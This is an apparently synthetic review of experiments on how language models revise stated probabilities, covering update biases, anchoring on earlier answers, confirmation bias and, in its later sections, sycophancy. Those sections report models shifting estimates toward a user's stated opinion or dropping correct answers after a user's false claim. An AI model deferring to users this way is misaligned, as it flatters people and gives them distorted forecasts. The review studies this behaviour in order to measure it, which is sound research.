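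In Zheng's (2026) *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock gained 75% of the time and a bad one 25%, and the model was not told which kind it had. Before each choice, the model was shown an image and described the memories it brought to mind. The instructions stated that the image was unrelated to the investment. After the choice, the model was shown the stock's result and gave the probability that the stock was good.

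Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that the stock is good. After *n* results, *k* of them gains, it is 1/(1 + 3^(*n* − 2*k*)), so two gains and one loss give 75%. If the probability is *p*, the stock's expected payoff is 10*p* − 5 dollars, which beats the bond only when *p* is above 80%. A model that estimates 75% should therefore choose the bond to maximize its expected payoff.

Zheng sorted the images into ten groups by pleasantness, and each step up raised the models' chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng multiplies this by ten to get the headline figure of 16.8 points, but the lowest and highest groups are only nine steps apart, so the difference between them is about 15 points. The models' stated probability rose by only 0.03 points per step, which was not significantly different from zero. A researcher who saw only the choices might have concluded that pleasant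 images made the models more hopeful about the stock.

The order of the questions explains part of this gap between choice and stated belief. The model made its choice soon after seeing the image, but was asked for the probability only after seeing the stock's result. When Zheng asked for the probability right after the image, the image's pleasantness had a small but significant effect on the answers, though its effect on choices was still much larger. The gap was smaller in the GPT-5 models, so it may shrink further as models improve.

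The images carried no information about the stock, so their effect is not a response to good or bad news. The stock's results did carry information, and the models' stated probabilities averaged 49%, against 50% under Bayes' rule. Models with learning rates anything like 0.87 for gains and 0.10 for losses should have ended up far too confident in the stock. This is only indirect evidence against an optimistic bias, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and the prompt told the models the exact odds.

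Other recent experiments suggest that both the effect of mood and the gap depend on the task. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models imagine emotional scenes before playing a 100-round card game in which the decks with the biggest prizes lose money overall. Emotion did not significantly change the models' choices on average, although anger made some models respond less to penalties.

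Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, compared the beliefs and actions of five frontier models as they chose laboratory experiments. Another model read their written reasoning and estimated which options each of the five believed were best. These estimates correlated at 0.76 with the beliefs implied by the experiments the five models chose. This result need not contradict Zheng's, because reasoning that leads up to a choice is likely to match it better than a probability given in answer to a separate question.

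Choice tasks work well for testing how readily a model gives up on an option after bad results, which matters if the model is spending its user's money, but they are poor at measuring how far it revises an estimate. To infer the estimate from the choices, a researcher has to make assumptions about how much the model tends to repeat its earlier choices, what it expected at the start and how much risk it accepts. Asking the model for a probability after every result avoids most of these assumptions and would show directly whether its estimate moves further after a win than after an equally informative loss.

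## Experiments on the probabilities that language models state

The closest equivalent of the belief update task given to a language model so far is in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, by Min Zeng and Rui Zhang. A model estimated the chance that a patient in intensive care would need a ventilator, then received evidence that the patient was getting better or worse. The estimate moved further after evidence that the patient was getting worse. Searches up to December 2026 found no study that gives a language model the original task with life events.

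This result is the opposite of that in the gambling experiments, where language models seemed to learn more from good results. Schubert and colleagues left open whether the asymmetry they found would also appear in tasks where it doesn't help the learner. Forecasting a patient's risk is one such task, because a forecaster gains nothing from updating unequally.

### Patients who get better or worse

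Zeng and Zhang used the hospital records of 2,000 patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator. The records included up to four snapshots of each patient's condition, taken 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission. At each snapshot, the model estimated the chance that the patient would go on a ventilator within the next 24 hours.

To test how the model responds to evidence, Zeng and Zhang took 4,545 pairs of consecutive snapshots and replaced the measurements in each later snapshot with invented ones. In the worsening versions, the patient breathed faster, had less oxygen in the blood and needed more supplemental oxygen than before. In the improving versions, each measurement changed by the same amount in the opposite direction, as far as physically possible. They also gave the model the patient's earlier measurements and its own earlier estimate, which were the same in every version.

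| Evidence | Breaths per minute | Blood oxygen, in points | Supplemental oxygen, in liters per minute | Average rise after worsening | Average fall after improvement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 | 1 | 16.43 | 11.66 | 4.78 |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 | 2 | 30.86 | 18.72 | 12.14 |
| Strong | 14 | 7 | 4 | 45.21 | 25.55 | 19.65 |

The differences come from unrounded values. Needing a ventilator is a bad outcome, so these are pessimistic update biases of about 5, 12 and 20 percentage points. Random variation in the answers can't explain these biases, because the model ran with its randomness turned off and its estimate stayed the same when the prompt said no new measurements were available. When the prompt repeated the old measurements, 97% of the estimates did not change.

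All of these figures come from one small open model, Qwen3-8B, with its written reasoning turned off. The study also tested seven other models, but only in a separate comparison of estimates made with and without the earlier answer in view. Qwen3-8B was also a poor forecaster. Across pairs of snapshots in which one patient would need a ventilator within a day and the other would not, it gave the first patient the higher risk about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

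Part of the asymmetry could arise because estimates have more room to move in one direction than the other, so Zeng and Zhang divided each rise by the distance from the earlier estimate to 100%, and each fall by the distance to zero. A rise from 20% to 60% and a fall from 20% to 10% both count as 0.5, because each uses half of the available room. The corrected difference between worsening and improving evidence was −0.030 for subtle evidence, 0.061 for moderate evidence and 0.158 for strong evidence. The correction slightly reversed the bias for subtle evidence, but some bias remained for moderate and strong evidence.

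The correction assumes that an unbiased model would use equal shares of the room above and below its estimate, but Bayes' rule does not require this. Suppose the earlier estimate is 20%, and the new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 if the patient is worse and 1/4 if the patient is better. The estimate should rise to 50% or fall to 5.9%. The rise uses 0.375 of the room above, and the fall uses 0.706 of the room below, so a model that followed Bayes' rule exactly would get a corrected difference of −0.33 and seem to favor good news. Starting from 80%, it would get +0.33.

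This affects how to interpret the results that Zeng and Zhang divide by the earlier estimate. After this correction, the difference for strong evidence was 0.324 in the group with the lowest estimates, and 0.046, 0.036 and 0.067 in the other three. A Bayesian with equally strong evidence in both directions would score below zero in the lowest group, so the correction probably understates the asymmetry there. In the highest group, a Bayesian would score above zero, so 0.067 is not evidence that the model gave bad news too much weight. The asymmetry that needs explaining is mostly in patients whom the model had considered fairly safe.

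### Other explanations for the asymmetry

Every question was about a bad event, so the experiment measures only the combined effect of valence and direction (*v* + *d* in the earlier notation), which is −12.14 for moderate evidence. This is not enough to conclude that language models overweight bad news about patients. Zeng and Zhang also studied a second bad event, the start of drugs that raise blood pressure, but did not repeat the comparison of worsening and improving evidence with it. A question about a good event, such as leaving intensive care within two days, would help separate the effects of valence and direction.

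The evidence may also have been stronger in one direction. Zeng and Zhang matched the changes by size, but equal changes in a measurement don't necessarily predict a patient's outcome equally well. Consider someone who breathes 16 times a minute, has a blood oxygen level of 97% and needs no supplemental oxygen. The strong worsening takes this patient to 30 breaths a minute, a level of 90% and 4 liters of oxygen a minute, which is alarming. The patient has little room for an equally large improvement. Blood oxygen cannot exceed 100%, supplemental oxygen cannot drop below zero, and a patient whose breathing slowed by the same 14 breaths, to 2 a minute, would be close to death. In another part of the study, Zeng and Zhang treat 12 to 20 breaths a minute as the normal range.

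Patients with near-normal measurements should be common in the group with the lowest estimates, where the asymmetry is largest. Unequal evidence therefore seems the most likely explanation for much of the asymmetry, although nobody has tested this. A researcher could use the hospital records to count how often each change occurs in patients who later need a ventilator and in those who don't, then calculate a Bayesian benchmark from the resulting likelihood ratios.

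Zeng and Zhang's clearest result is that the model's new estimate rose with the earlier estimate it was given. They kept a patient's current measurements the same and told the model that its previous estimate had been 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Changing that number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. The old estimate should have added very little, because the measurements in the prompt already covered the preceding 24 hours, which was these patients' whole stay in intensive care.

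Seeing the earlier answer also increased the average error of forecasts in all eight models (4 to 32 billion parameters), by between 0.4 and 3.6 points. Zeng and Zhang tried warning Qwen3-8B that the previous assessment might be wrong or out of date. The warning reduced the old estimate's influence by 1.3 points but increased the average error by 0.4 points. An evaluator who leaves the first estimate in the conversation will therefore measure the influence of that estimate along with the response to the evidence.

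### What OptimismBench measures

Other researchers have looked for optimism in single estimates. Cho and Koshiyama based their comparison of success and failure estimates on 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, public policy, health habits and similar matters. Their score for each scenario is

P(success) + P(failure) − 100

and they call a positive average optimistic. By this measure 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, with scores from 4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The two pessimistic models both came from Anthropic, with −5.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 6.1.

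The name of the score is misleading, because the formula treats success and failure alike. The score detects a tendency to overstate the probability of whichever outcome the question mentions. A model that answers 70% for success and 45% for failure scores 15, and it would score the same if the two answers were swapped. A model that answers 90% for success and 10% for failure is optimistic and perfectly consistent, but it scores zero. Cho and Koshiyama introduce the problem with a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, but their formula gives that model a score of −15, which they would call pessimistic.

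For six of the models, Cho and Koshiyama report the average answers separately, from a pilot with five runs. The last column of the table shows the average of the success answer and 100 minus the failure answer, which cancels any tendency to overstate the probability of whichever outcome the question asks about.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Score | Balanced estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
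| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | 13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | 9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | 6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | 5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | 3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

The balanced estimates are all within about 5 points of each other. Those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, supposedly the pessimist, are about as optimistic as Claude Haiku 4.5's and slightly more optimistic than Gemini Pro 3.1's. The scenarios are invented and have no true success rate, so it is unknown whether any model's estimates are too optimistic. The finding that 14 of 16 models are optimists therefore doesn't hold up. Most models do give two opposite outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%, which matters for the belief update task. If an evaluator asked about survival before the evidence and failure after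 it, this tendency alone would look like an update.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models, which have learned only to predict text, with chat versions trained further to answer users. The further training lowered the score in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. In the smallest Llama model, the average answers for success and failure added up to 66% before this training and 107% after it. Some of the comparisons are rough, since two of the base Llama models gave a readable answer only about 60% of the time. Still, this training can change stated probabilities a great deal, and its effect differs between families, so a result for one family, such as Zeng and Zhang's for Qwen3-8B, may not apply to another.

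There is better evidence of hopefulness in an older model, GPT-4. Liu and Kirshner (2024), in *The Futures Too Bright*, found that its forecasts were too positive when they concerned individual people. The bias shrank when the same task and data were about something other than people. A general preference for high numbers should have affected both versions, so the difference suggests that it mattered whether the forecast was about people. Liu and Kirshner attribute the bias partly to GPT-4's ability to build a positive story from descriptive information.

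### Why a hopeful estimate is not a hopeful update

A model whose single estimates are clearly too optimistic may still update correctly on new evidence. Suppose a startup has a 50% chance of surviving and a model estimates 70%. The model then reads either a favorable report with a likelihood ratio of 2 or an unfavorable one with a ratio of 1/2. If it applies Bayes' rule to its own estimate, that estimate rises 12.4 points to 82.4% or falls 16.2 points to 53.8%. The model would therefore show a pessimistic update bias of 3.8 points, despite its optimistic starting estimate and correct updating. A model that started at 30% would rise by 16.2 points or fall by 12.4, and would show an optimistic bias of the same size.

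A biased first estimate therefore tends to push the measured update bias in the opposite direction, because it leaves less room to move on the side it already favors. Measuring changes in log-odds removes this effect, since both models then move by 0.69 in either direction. A model whose first estimate is accurate can still update with a bias. For example, it could start at exactly 50% and give unfavorable reports half their proper weight.

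One part of Cho and Koshiyama's study comes closer to testing how models update. They added a single favorable or unfavorable sentence to each scenario, for instance that a founder had ten years of experience in the industry or had never run a startup. In GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, favorable sentences raised estimates by 13 to 15 points and unfavorable ones lowered them by 7 to 10. Favorable sentences therefore had the larger effect, the reverse of the result for ventilators. However, Cho and Koshiyama did not match the sentences for strength, and ten years of experience may well be more informative about a founder than inexperience, since inexperience is the usual case.

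Upward revisions were larger in both studies, although a higher estimate meant bad news for the patients in one and good news for the founders in the other. A tendency to raise estimates more readily than lower them could produce both results without any preference about outcomes.

Cho and Koshiyama also tested whether estimates keep moving the right way as evidence grows stronger in steps. In the English version, five models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons. Qwen3-8B did much better on the hospital data, where its revisions grew with the strength of the evidence in at least 97% of cases. Blood oxygen readings of 95% and 90% are easier to rank than two sentences about a founder. An evaluator who uses verbal evidence needs many items, because frequent errors in direction could hide a bias of a few points.

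### Evidence stated as fact or as hearsay

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, used everyday scenes to measure both upward and downward changes in stated probabilities. Each item had a description of a scene, a statement that might be true of it, and two new sentences, one that people had judged to make the statement more likely and one to make it less likely. Jhang gives the example of wet ground, which suggests that it has rained, and a nearby water-splashing festival, which weakens that conclusion.

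Most scenes like these are neither good nor bad news for anyone, so they come close to testing direction alone. The models gave their first and second estimates in separate conversations, without seeing their earlier answers. The people who wrote the sentences also set each item's direction in advance, so a chance error in the first estimate can't put an item in the wrong group.

Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. The probabilities stated by every configuration moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 points. The table gives the average movement for seven of them, first when the prompt introduced the new sentence as something "you learned" and then when it introduced the sentence with "Someone said that".

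| Model | Up, as fact | Down, as fact | Up, as hearsay | Down, as hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.9 | 21.3 | 15.0 | 18.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 14.4 | 25.6 | 4.7 | 25.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.8 | 17.3 | 16.1 | 17.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.9 | 24.7 | 23.3 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 25.4 | 18.6 | 24.0 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.9 | 26.4 | 25.5 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 27.9 | 28.7 | 24.9 | 23.5 |

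When evidence was stated as fact, GPT-6.1 Sol, gpt-oss-120b and both versions of Gemini raised and lowered their estimates by almost equal amounts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised its estimates more than it lowered them, and the two smallest models did the opposite. One of those two is Qwen3-8B, the model that made larger increases in the hospital experiment, and it ran with reasoning turned off in both studies. A fixed tendency to raise numbers therefore doesn't explain its ventilator result, though its first estimates may have left more room to go down in one study and more room to go up in the other.

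None of these differences is necessarily a bias. The people who judged the sentences recorded whether each one supported or weakened a statement, but not how strongly, so the weakening sentences could have been stronger evidence than the supporting ones. Jhang therefore makes no claim about how much the models should have changed their probabilities.

The effect of the wording is easier to interpret, because the same sentences appear in both versions. In 13 of the 15 configurations, hearsay moved estimates significantly less in the right direction, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. This is sensible, since a rumor deserves less trust than a fact, but the reduction was not always equal for rises and falls. In GPT-6.1 Sol, hearsay reduced the average rise by 2.6 points and the average fall by 8.2. Jhang noticed this difference only after seeing the results and did not test it. OLMo-2-7B showed the opposite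 pattern, with almost all of the reduction in the rises.

A careless choice of sources could therefore create a false update bias. Suppose an evaluator asks GPT-6.1 Sol whether a company will survive, and presents the good news as fact but the bad news as someone's claim. If the model treats the news as it treated Jhang's scenes, its estimate will rise by 25.9 points after the good news and fall by 16.5 after the bad, an apparent optimistic bias of 9.4 points. Real news could easily have this pattern, since companies announce their successes and often leave others to report their failures.

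How a model is asked for a probability also affects how much room it has to update. When Jhang asked for a single number, about 30% of Qwen3-8B's answers, 42% of OLMo-2-7B's and 25% of GPT-6.1 Sol's were at most 5% or at least 95%. When Jhang then asked for five estimates with a weight for each and took the weighted average, these shares fell to 4%, 5% and 14%, respectively.

With this method, the smaller models moved less in the right direction. Their average movement fell from 18.6 points to 10.7 in Qwen3-8B and from about 20 to 6.3 in OLMo-2-7B, so an evaluator who used the method could mistake an effect of the question for conservatism. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 2.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no clear loss. Newer models also gave more consistent answers. When Jhang asked a model the same single-number question twice, the two answers differed by 9.6 points on average in Qwen3-8B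 but by 2.3 in GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Forecasts revised after real news

Researchers can control the direction and strength of invented evidence, but users mostly give models real news. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built a test called EvolveCast from 1,613 pairs of forecasting questions and news items. The questions came from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events such as elections and product launches. Six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters gave a forecast before and after reading the news. Nobody can calculate how far a headline should move a forecast under Bayes' rule, so the researchers compared each revision with the change in the average human forecast over the same period.

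Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models often moved in the right direction but much too little. The figures give only moderate support for this. When the changes were sorted into up, down and no change, the best model agreed with the human forecasters 35% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. The models also had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not express a revision from 60% to 65%, which may explain some of their apparent failures to respond.

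The main measure of size is the squared difference between the model's revision and the human one. It increases equally whether the model revises too little or too much, and Jhang points out that the main results never directly compare the sizes of the model and human revisions. The revisions are also on different scales, because Yuan and colleagues apply a formula to human forecasts that converts 100% to 0.73, while a model's top answer of 10 becomes 1.

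The models did better when asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The best model agreed with the human forecasters 49% of the time. The two larger models tested this way favored "no change", which fits the claim that they respond too little. They were less accurate when given every news item since the question opened instead of only the latest. One model wrongly predicted a rise in 278 cases where the human forecast had not changed, compared with 221 when it was given only the latest item.

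Yuan and colleagues did not classify the outcomes as good or bad, so that upward drift is not evidence of optimism. A higher probability could refer to a peace agreement in one question and a recession in another. Someone could label the outcomes and compare revisions for the good and bad ones, although many political outcomes are good for some people and bad for others.

Akke and colleagues found that newer frontier models, when choosing laboratory experiments, revised their beliefs more in response to new data than a rational agent would. The models replaced most of their prior beliefs after the first results, and their later revisions were closer to the rational ones. The two studies used models of very different sizes and ages. Their tasks also differed greatly, since a few measurements from the experiment at hand are much clearer evidence than a headline that may not be relevant.

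### Evidence against an earlier conclusion

A model could also resist new information because it contradicts an earlier answer. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) used invented words to test nine models for this kind of confirmation bias. For example, a conversation might state that a Kitylu is normally an Atool and that a certain object is a Kitylu. The model should conclude that the object is an Atool, but withdraw that conclusion if it is later told that the object is an exception. After each new fact, the model answered yes, no or unknown.

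Sadhu and colleagues looked at turns where the model had just answered yes, and compared the model's accuracy after supporting and defeating evidence. In the part of the test with general rules and exceptions, GPT-5.1 was right 97% of the time after supporting evidence and 3.5% of the time after defeating evidence. The gap was 94 points for GPT-5.1, 67 for GPT-5-mini and 55 for Llama-3.1-70B, but only 9 for Gemma-4-31B. In a second part, where objects inherit properties from their categories, GPT-5.1's gap was 25 points.

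These gaps show a failure to revise, but they don't establish that the models gave contrary evidence less weight. After supporting evidence the correct answer is still yes, so a model that only repeated its earlier answer would score 100% on those turns and zero on the others. GPT-5.1 came very close to that pattern. Separating confirmation bias from repetition would also require turns where the model had answered no and new evidence made yes the correct answer.

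GPT-5-mini correctly classified defeating evidence as weakening the conclusion 95% of the time, but changed its answer on only 20% of those turns. A yes-or-no question can't show whether the model had become less sure. Someone whose confidence drops from 95% to 60% will answer yes both times, so detecting the change requires a stated probability.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced Qwen3-32B's gap from 67 points to less than 1 in the part of the test with exceptions. Results from a model with its reasoning turned off, which include all of Zeng and Zhang's, may therefore be a poor guide to the same model with reasoning turned on. The order of the questions also mattered. One of the Gemma models seemed to have no bias when it gave its yes-or-no answer before describing the effect of the evidence, but had a gap of 26 points when Sadhu and colleagues reversed the two questions.

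*DERELAB* can't test for an optimistic update bias because it uses invented words, which carry no good or bad news. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, advice that opposed a model's answer moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule required, compared with about 1.1 times for advice that agreed with it. *DERELAB*'s results therefore don't mean that models resist every challenge to an earlier answer.

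## Experiments on sycophancy and change of mind

Most experiments on sycophancy have the user state an opinion, then measure how far the model moves toward it. They seldom vary what the user hopes for or stands to gain, although people who ask a chatbot about their own future often reveal both, along with their opinion. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about whether models favor good news, and some suggest the opposite.

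### Outcome, hope and stated view

Suppose a founder asks a language model how likely their startup is to survive two more years. Usually the founder would benefit from survival, hopes for it, and says it is likely. But a founder who expects the company to fail may still hope it survives, and an exhausted founder may hope it closes even though survival would make them rich.

The model then reads one of two equally strong reports, either of a new contract (likelihood ratio 2) or of the loss of a customer (likelihood ratio 1/2). The table shows which report would get too much weight under each of three biases. In every row, the founder would benefit financially from the company's survival.

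| The founder | Bias toward good news | Deference to the stated view | Deference to the hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopes for survival and says it is likely | Contract | Contract | Contract |
| Hopes for survival but says the company is finished | Contract | Lost customer | Contract |
| Hopes the company closes and says it is finished | Contract | Lost customer | Lost customer |
| Hopes the company closes but says it will survive | Contract | Contract | Lost customer |

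The last two columns show two forms of sycophancy, which differ whenever the founder hopes for one thing and expects another. The first row is the ordinary conversation, where all three biases predict the same thing.

Sycophancy can also create an update bias in a model that weighs both reports equally. Suppose the model's first estimate is 50%, and hearing the founder's optimistic opinion adds 0.4 to its log-odds. If the founder gives this opinion along with the report, the estimate rises to 74.9% after the contract and falls to 42.7% after the lost customer, an apparent optimistic bias of 17.6 points. If the founder gives the opinion before the first estimate, the model starts at 59.9% and ends at the same two estimates, so the bias is −2.1 points.

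Cho and Koshiyama came close to varying only who benefits. They described the same plan as belonging to "a person", to "you" or to "your friend", and found that the optimism score changed by less than 2 points in the two models they tested. They took this as evidence against sycophancy. But the score adds the answers for success and failure, so it would not have changed if the word "you" had raised a model's estimate of success by 10 points and lowered its estimate of failure by 10.

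A search in December 2026 found no experiment that varies only what the user hopes for.

### The user's opinion as evidence

Showing that a model defers too much requires a standard for how far it should have moved. In BASIL, Atwell and colleagues build one from the model's own answers. They ask the model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome. For example, a model might give a negotiation a 40% chance of ending in a deal, and estimate the chance of a certain concession at 60% if there will be a deal and 30% if there won't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the Bayesian benchmark after the concession is 57%. If the model answers 65% when asked directly, it has moved 8 points further than its other answers imply it should.

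This method doesn't require a correct answer, so it also works for moral questions. However, any mistakes in the likelihoods the model states carry over into the results, and a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Atwell and colleagues used the method on three tasks: predicting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether behavior is acceptable in a given country. A language model wrote the evidence for the first two. Two annotators rated as high quality 77% of the samples they checked for the conversation task and 92% of those for the moral task.

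To add an opinion, the researchers attribute a belief that the outcome will occur either to a named third person or to the user ("I believe"). The third person serves as a control, because a model could reasonably treat anyone's opinion as evidence. The table shows the average change in log-odds when each model gave a single answer with its randomness set to zero. (The first two columns don't always add up to the third in the published results.)

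| Model | Third person's opinion, compared with none | User's opinion, compared with third person's | User's opinion, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The user's opinion would move Llama 3.2 1B from 50% to 76% and GPT-4o mini from 50% to 60%. A stranger's opinion would move GPT-4o mini to 58%, so only 2 of those 10 percentage points depend on the opinion being the user's.

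The control is imperfect in two ways. Atwell and colleagues note that quoting only one side may hint at the user's view, in which case some of the response to the third person is also sycophancy. On the other hand, users often know more about their own situation than a stranger does, which could justify giving their opinions some of the extra weight.

Sycophancy can also make a model's answers more accurate. Suppose the Bayesian benchmark is 70%, but a cautious model answers 60%. If the user says the outcome is likely and the model moves to 66%, its error drops from 10 points to 4. If the model had started at 75%, the same 6-point increase would have raised its error from 5 points to 11.

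Atwell and colleagues found this pattern in every model. When GPT-4o mini's estimate was already above the benchmark and the user's opinion raised it further, the root-mean-square error grew by 9.7 points. When the estimate was below the benchmark and the opinion raised it, the error shrank by 10.4 points. Across all cases, the two effects nearly canceled out, and the error fell by 1.2 points.

Much of this result follows from arithmetic, because an estimate that is too high and then rises must end up further from the benchmark, while one that is too low and then rises must end up closer unless it overshoots by a lot. The sizes of the changes are still informative because they show how an overall error score can hide sycophancy. Removing the sycophancy from a model that updates too little could make its forecasts worse. The benchmark also leaves out the user's opinion, so some of what BASIL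 counts as error may be a reasonable response to what the user knows.

Atwell and colleagues then tried to remove the problem by training Llama 3.2 1B. One method trained the model on its own most consistent answers, repeated across the three versions of the prompt. The extra weight on the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but mostly because the weight on a third person's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. When the researchers averaged five answers per question, the total effect of the user's opinion grew from 0.51 to 0.77. A second method, which rewarded the more Bayesian of two candidate answers, worked better and reduced the total effect under both ways of asking.

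### Advice for and against an earlier answer

In BASIL, the opinion always favors the outcome in the question. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues compared advice for and against a model's own answer in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint, and a later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

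Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt reported the answer and accuracy (50% to 100%) of another language model. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They could also show Gemma its first answer or hide it by replacing it with "xx", which is impossible with people because they remember what they said.

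The researchers measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answer letters, after adjusting them to match its accuracy. Suppose it is 75% sure of its answer and the adviser is right 70% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, agreement should raise its confidence by 12.5 points to 87.5%, and disagreement should lower it by 18.75 points to 56.25%. The ratios of actual to correct movement mentioned earlier, 1.095 for supporting advice and 2.58 for opposing advice, come from trials in which the first answer was hidden. At those ratios, Gemma's confidence on this question would rise to 89% after agreement and fall to 27% after disagreement.

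Differences in how far confidence could move explain little of the gap in this example, since the same moves are still 1.13 and 2.49 times the correct size when measured in log-odds. Random variation is also an unlikely cause, since Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right on average when its answer was hidden and the adviser gave no answer.

The next table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian benchmark, in percentage points.

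| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 21.0 |
| Supporting | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| Opposing | −30.0 | 8.6 |

Showing the model its own answer made it far more confident in that answer, although this added no new information. On average across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the original answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. The model usually abandoned the visible answer when the researchers had replaced it with a plainly wrong one, so it was not simply copying. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model.

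When Gemma could see its first answer, it was only 8.6 points too confident after receiving opposing advice, but this small error is the net result of two large, opposite ones. Seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence, and once the researchers subtracted that boost, the advice had moved the model about twice as far as it should have. An evaluator who always leaves the first answer in the conversation could therefore mistake these errors for nearly correct updating.

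Gemma gave opposing advice more weight than supporting advice, whereas a simple preference for agreeable news should have produced the opposite result. The closest thing to good news in this experiment is learning that another model agrees, which is similar to a person learning that they scored in the top half on an intelligence test.

Sycophancy doesn't fully explain the results either. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential to criticism. But they argue that a merely deferential model should overweight agreement as well as disagreement, and should not favor an answer because it is visible. They propose two separate causes: a strong reaction to contradiction and a tendency to stay consistent with a visible answer. GPT-4o and the larger Gemma 3 27B showed the same two patterns.

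If a model overreacts to evidence that contradicts its estimate, whether it looks optimistic or pessimistic would depend on its starting estimate. A model that expects a startup to survive would overreact to the lost customer and look pessimistic, while one that expects the startup to fail would overreact to the contract and look optimistic. It is unknown whether this happens with real news, because the tests used city latitudes, which nobody gains or loses from, and advice about which answer is right, which differs from evidence about the world.

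The studies also measure confidence differently. BASIL uses probabilities the model states in words, while Kumaran and colleagues use the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. These two measures may not agree. The title of Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, indicates that stated confidence may reflect how committed a model is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

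### Less sycophancy, less correction

Shapira and colleagues tested what else changes when models defer less, which is the obvious remedy if they defer too readily. They gave two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) multiple-choice questions the models could answer correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. They attributed the claim to the user, a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool.

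The models followed false claims from every kind of source. The user had more influence than a neutral third party, as in BASIL, but less than an expert or a reference work. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. This is roughly how a sensible reader treats evidence, except that a user's unsupported claim should rarely overturn a correct answer.

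Shapira and colleagues also told the models who would see the answer. In one version it was the user, who might respond, and in the other it was only an independent grader checking facts. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both, which suggests that the models weren't agreeing only because the user would see the answer. The models could still have learned to agree because it won approval, then kept doing so even when the user wouldn't see the answer.

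The comparison between two Claude models shows why a low sycophancy score can mislead. On half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the added claim supported the right answer.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a reliable source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored reliable sources most of the time, even when they would have corrected a mistake. An update bias near zero could likewise come from a model that rarely revises its estimates, whether the evidence is favorable or unfavorable.

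Instructions to resist the user also made models follow reliable sources less, although the instructions mentioned only the user. The drop in following the user correlated with the drop in following reliable sources at 0.87 across the frontier models and 0.90 in the open models, where the researchers also tried changing the models' internal activity.

To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose weights are public. They used examples of sycophancy to find 1,000 weights in each model (about one in ten million) that supported the behavior, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, and the models' general abilities hardly changed. But the models also became less likely to accept corrections from credible sources, even though the researchers had not used examples of such corrections to choose the weights.

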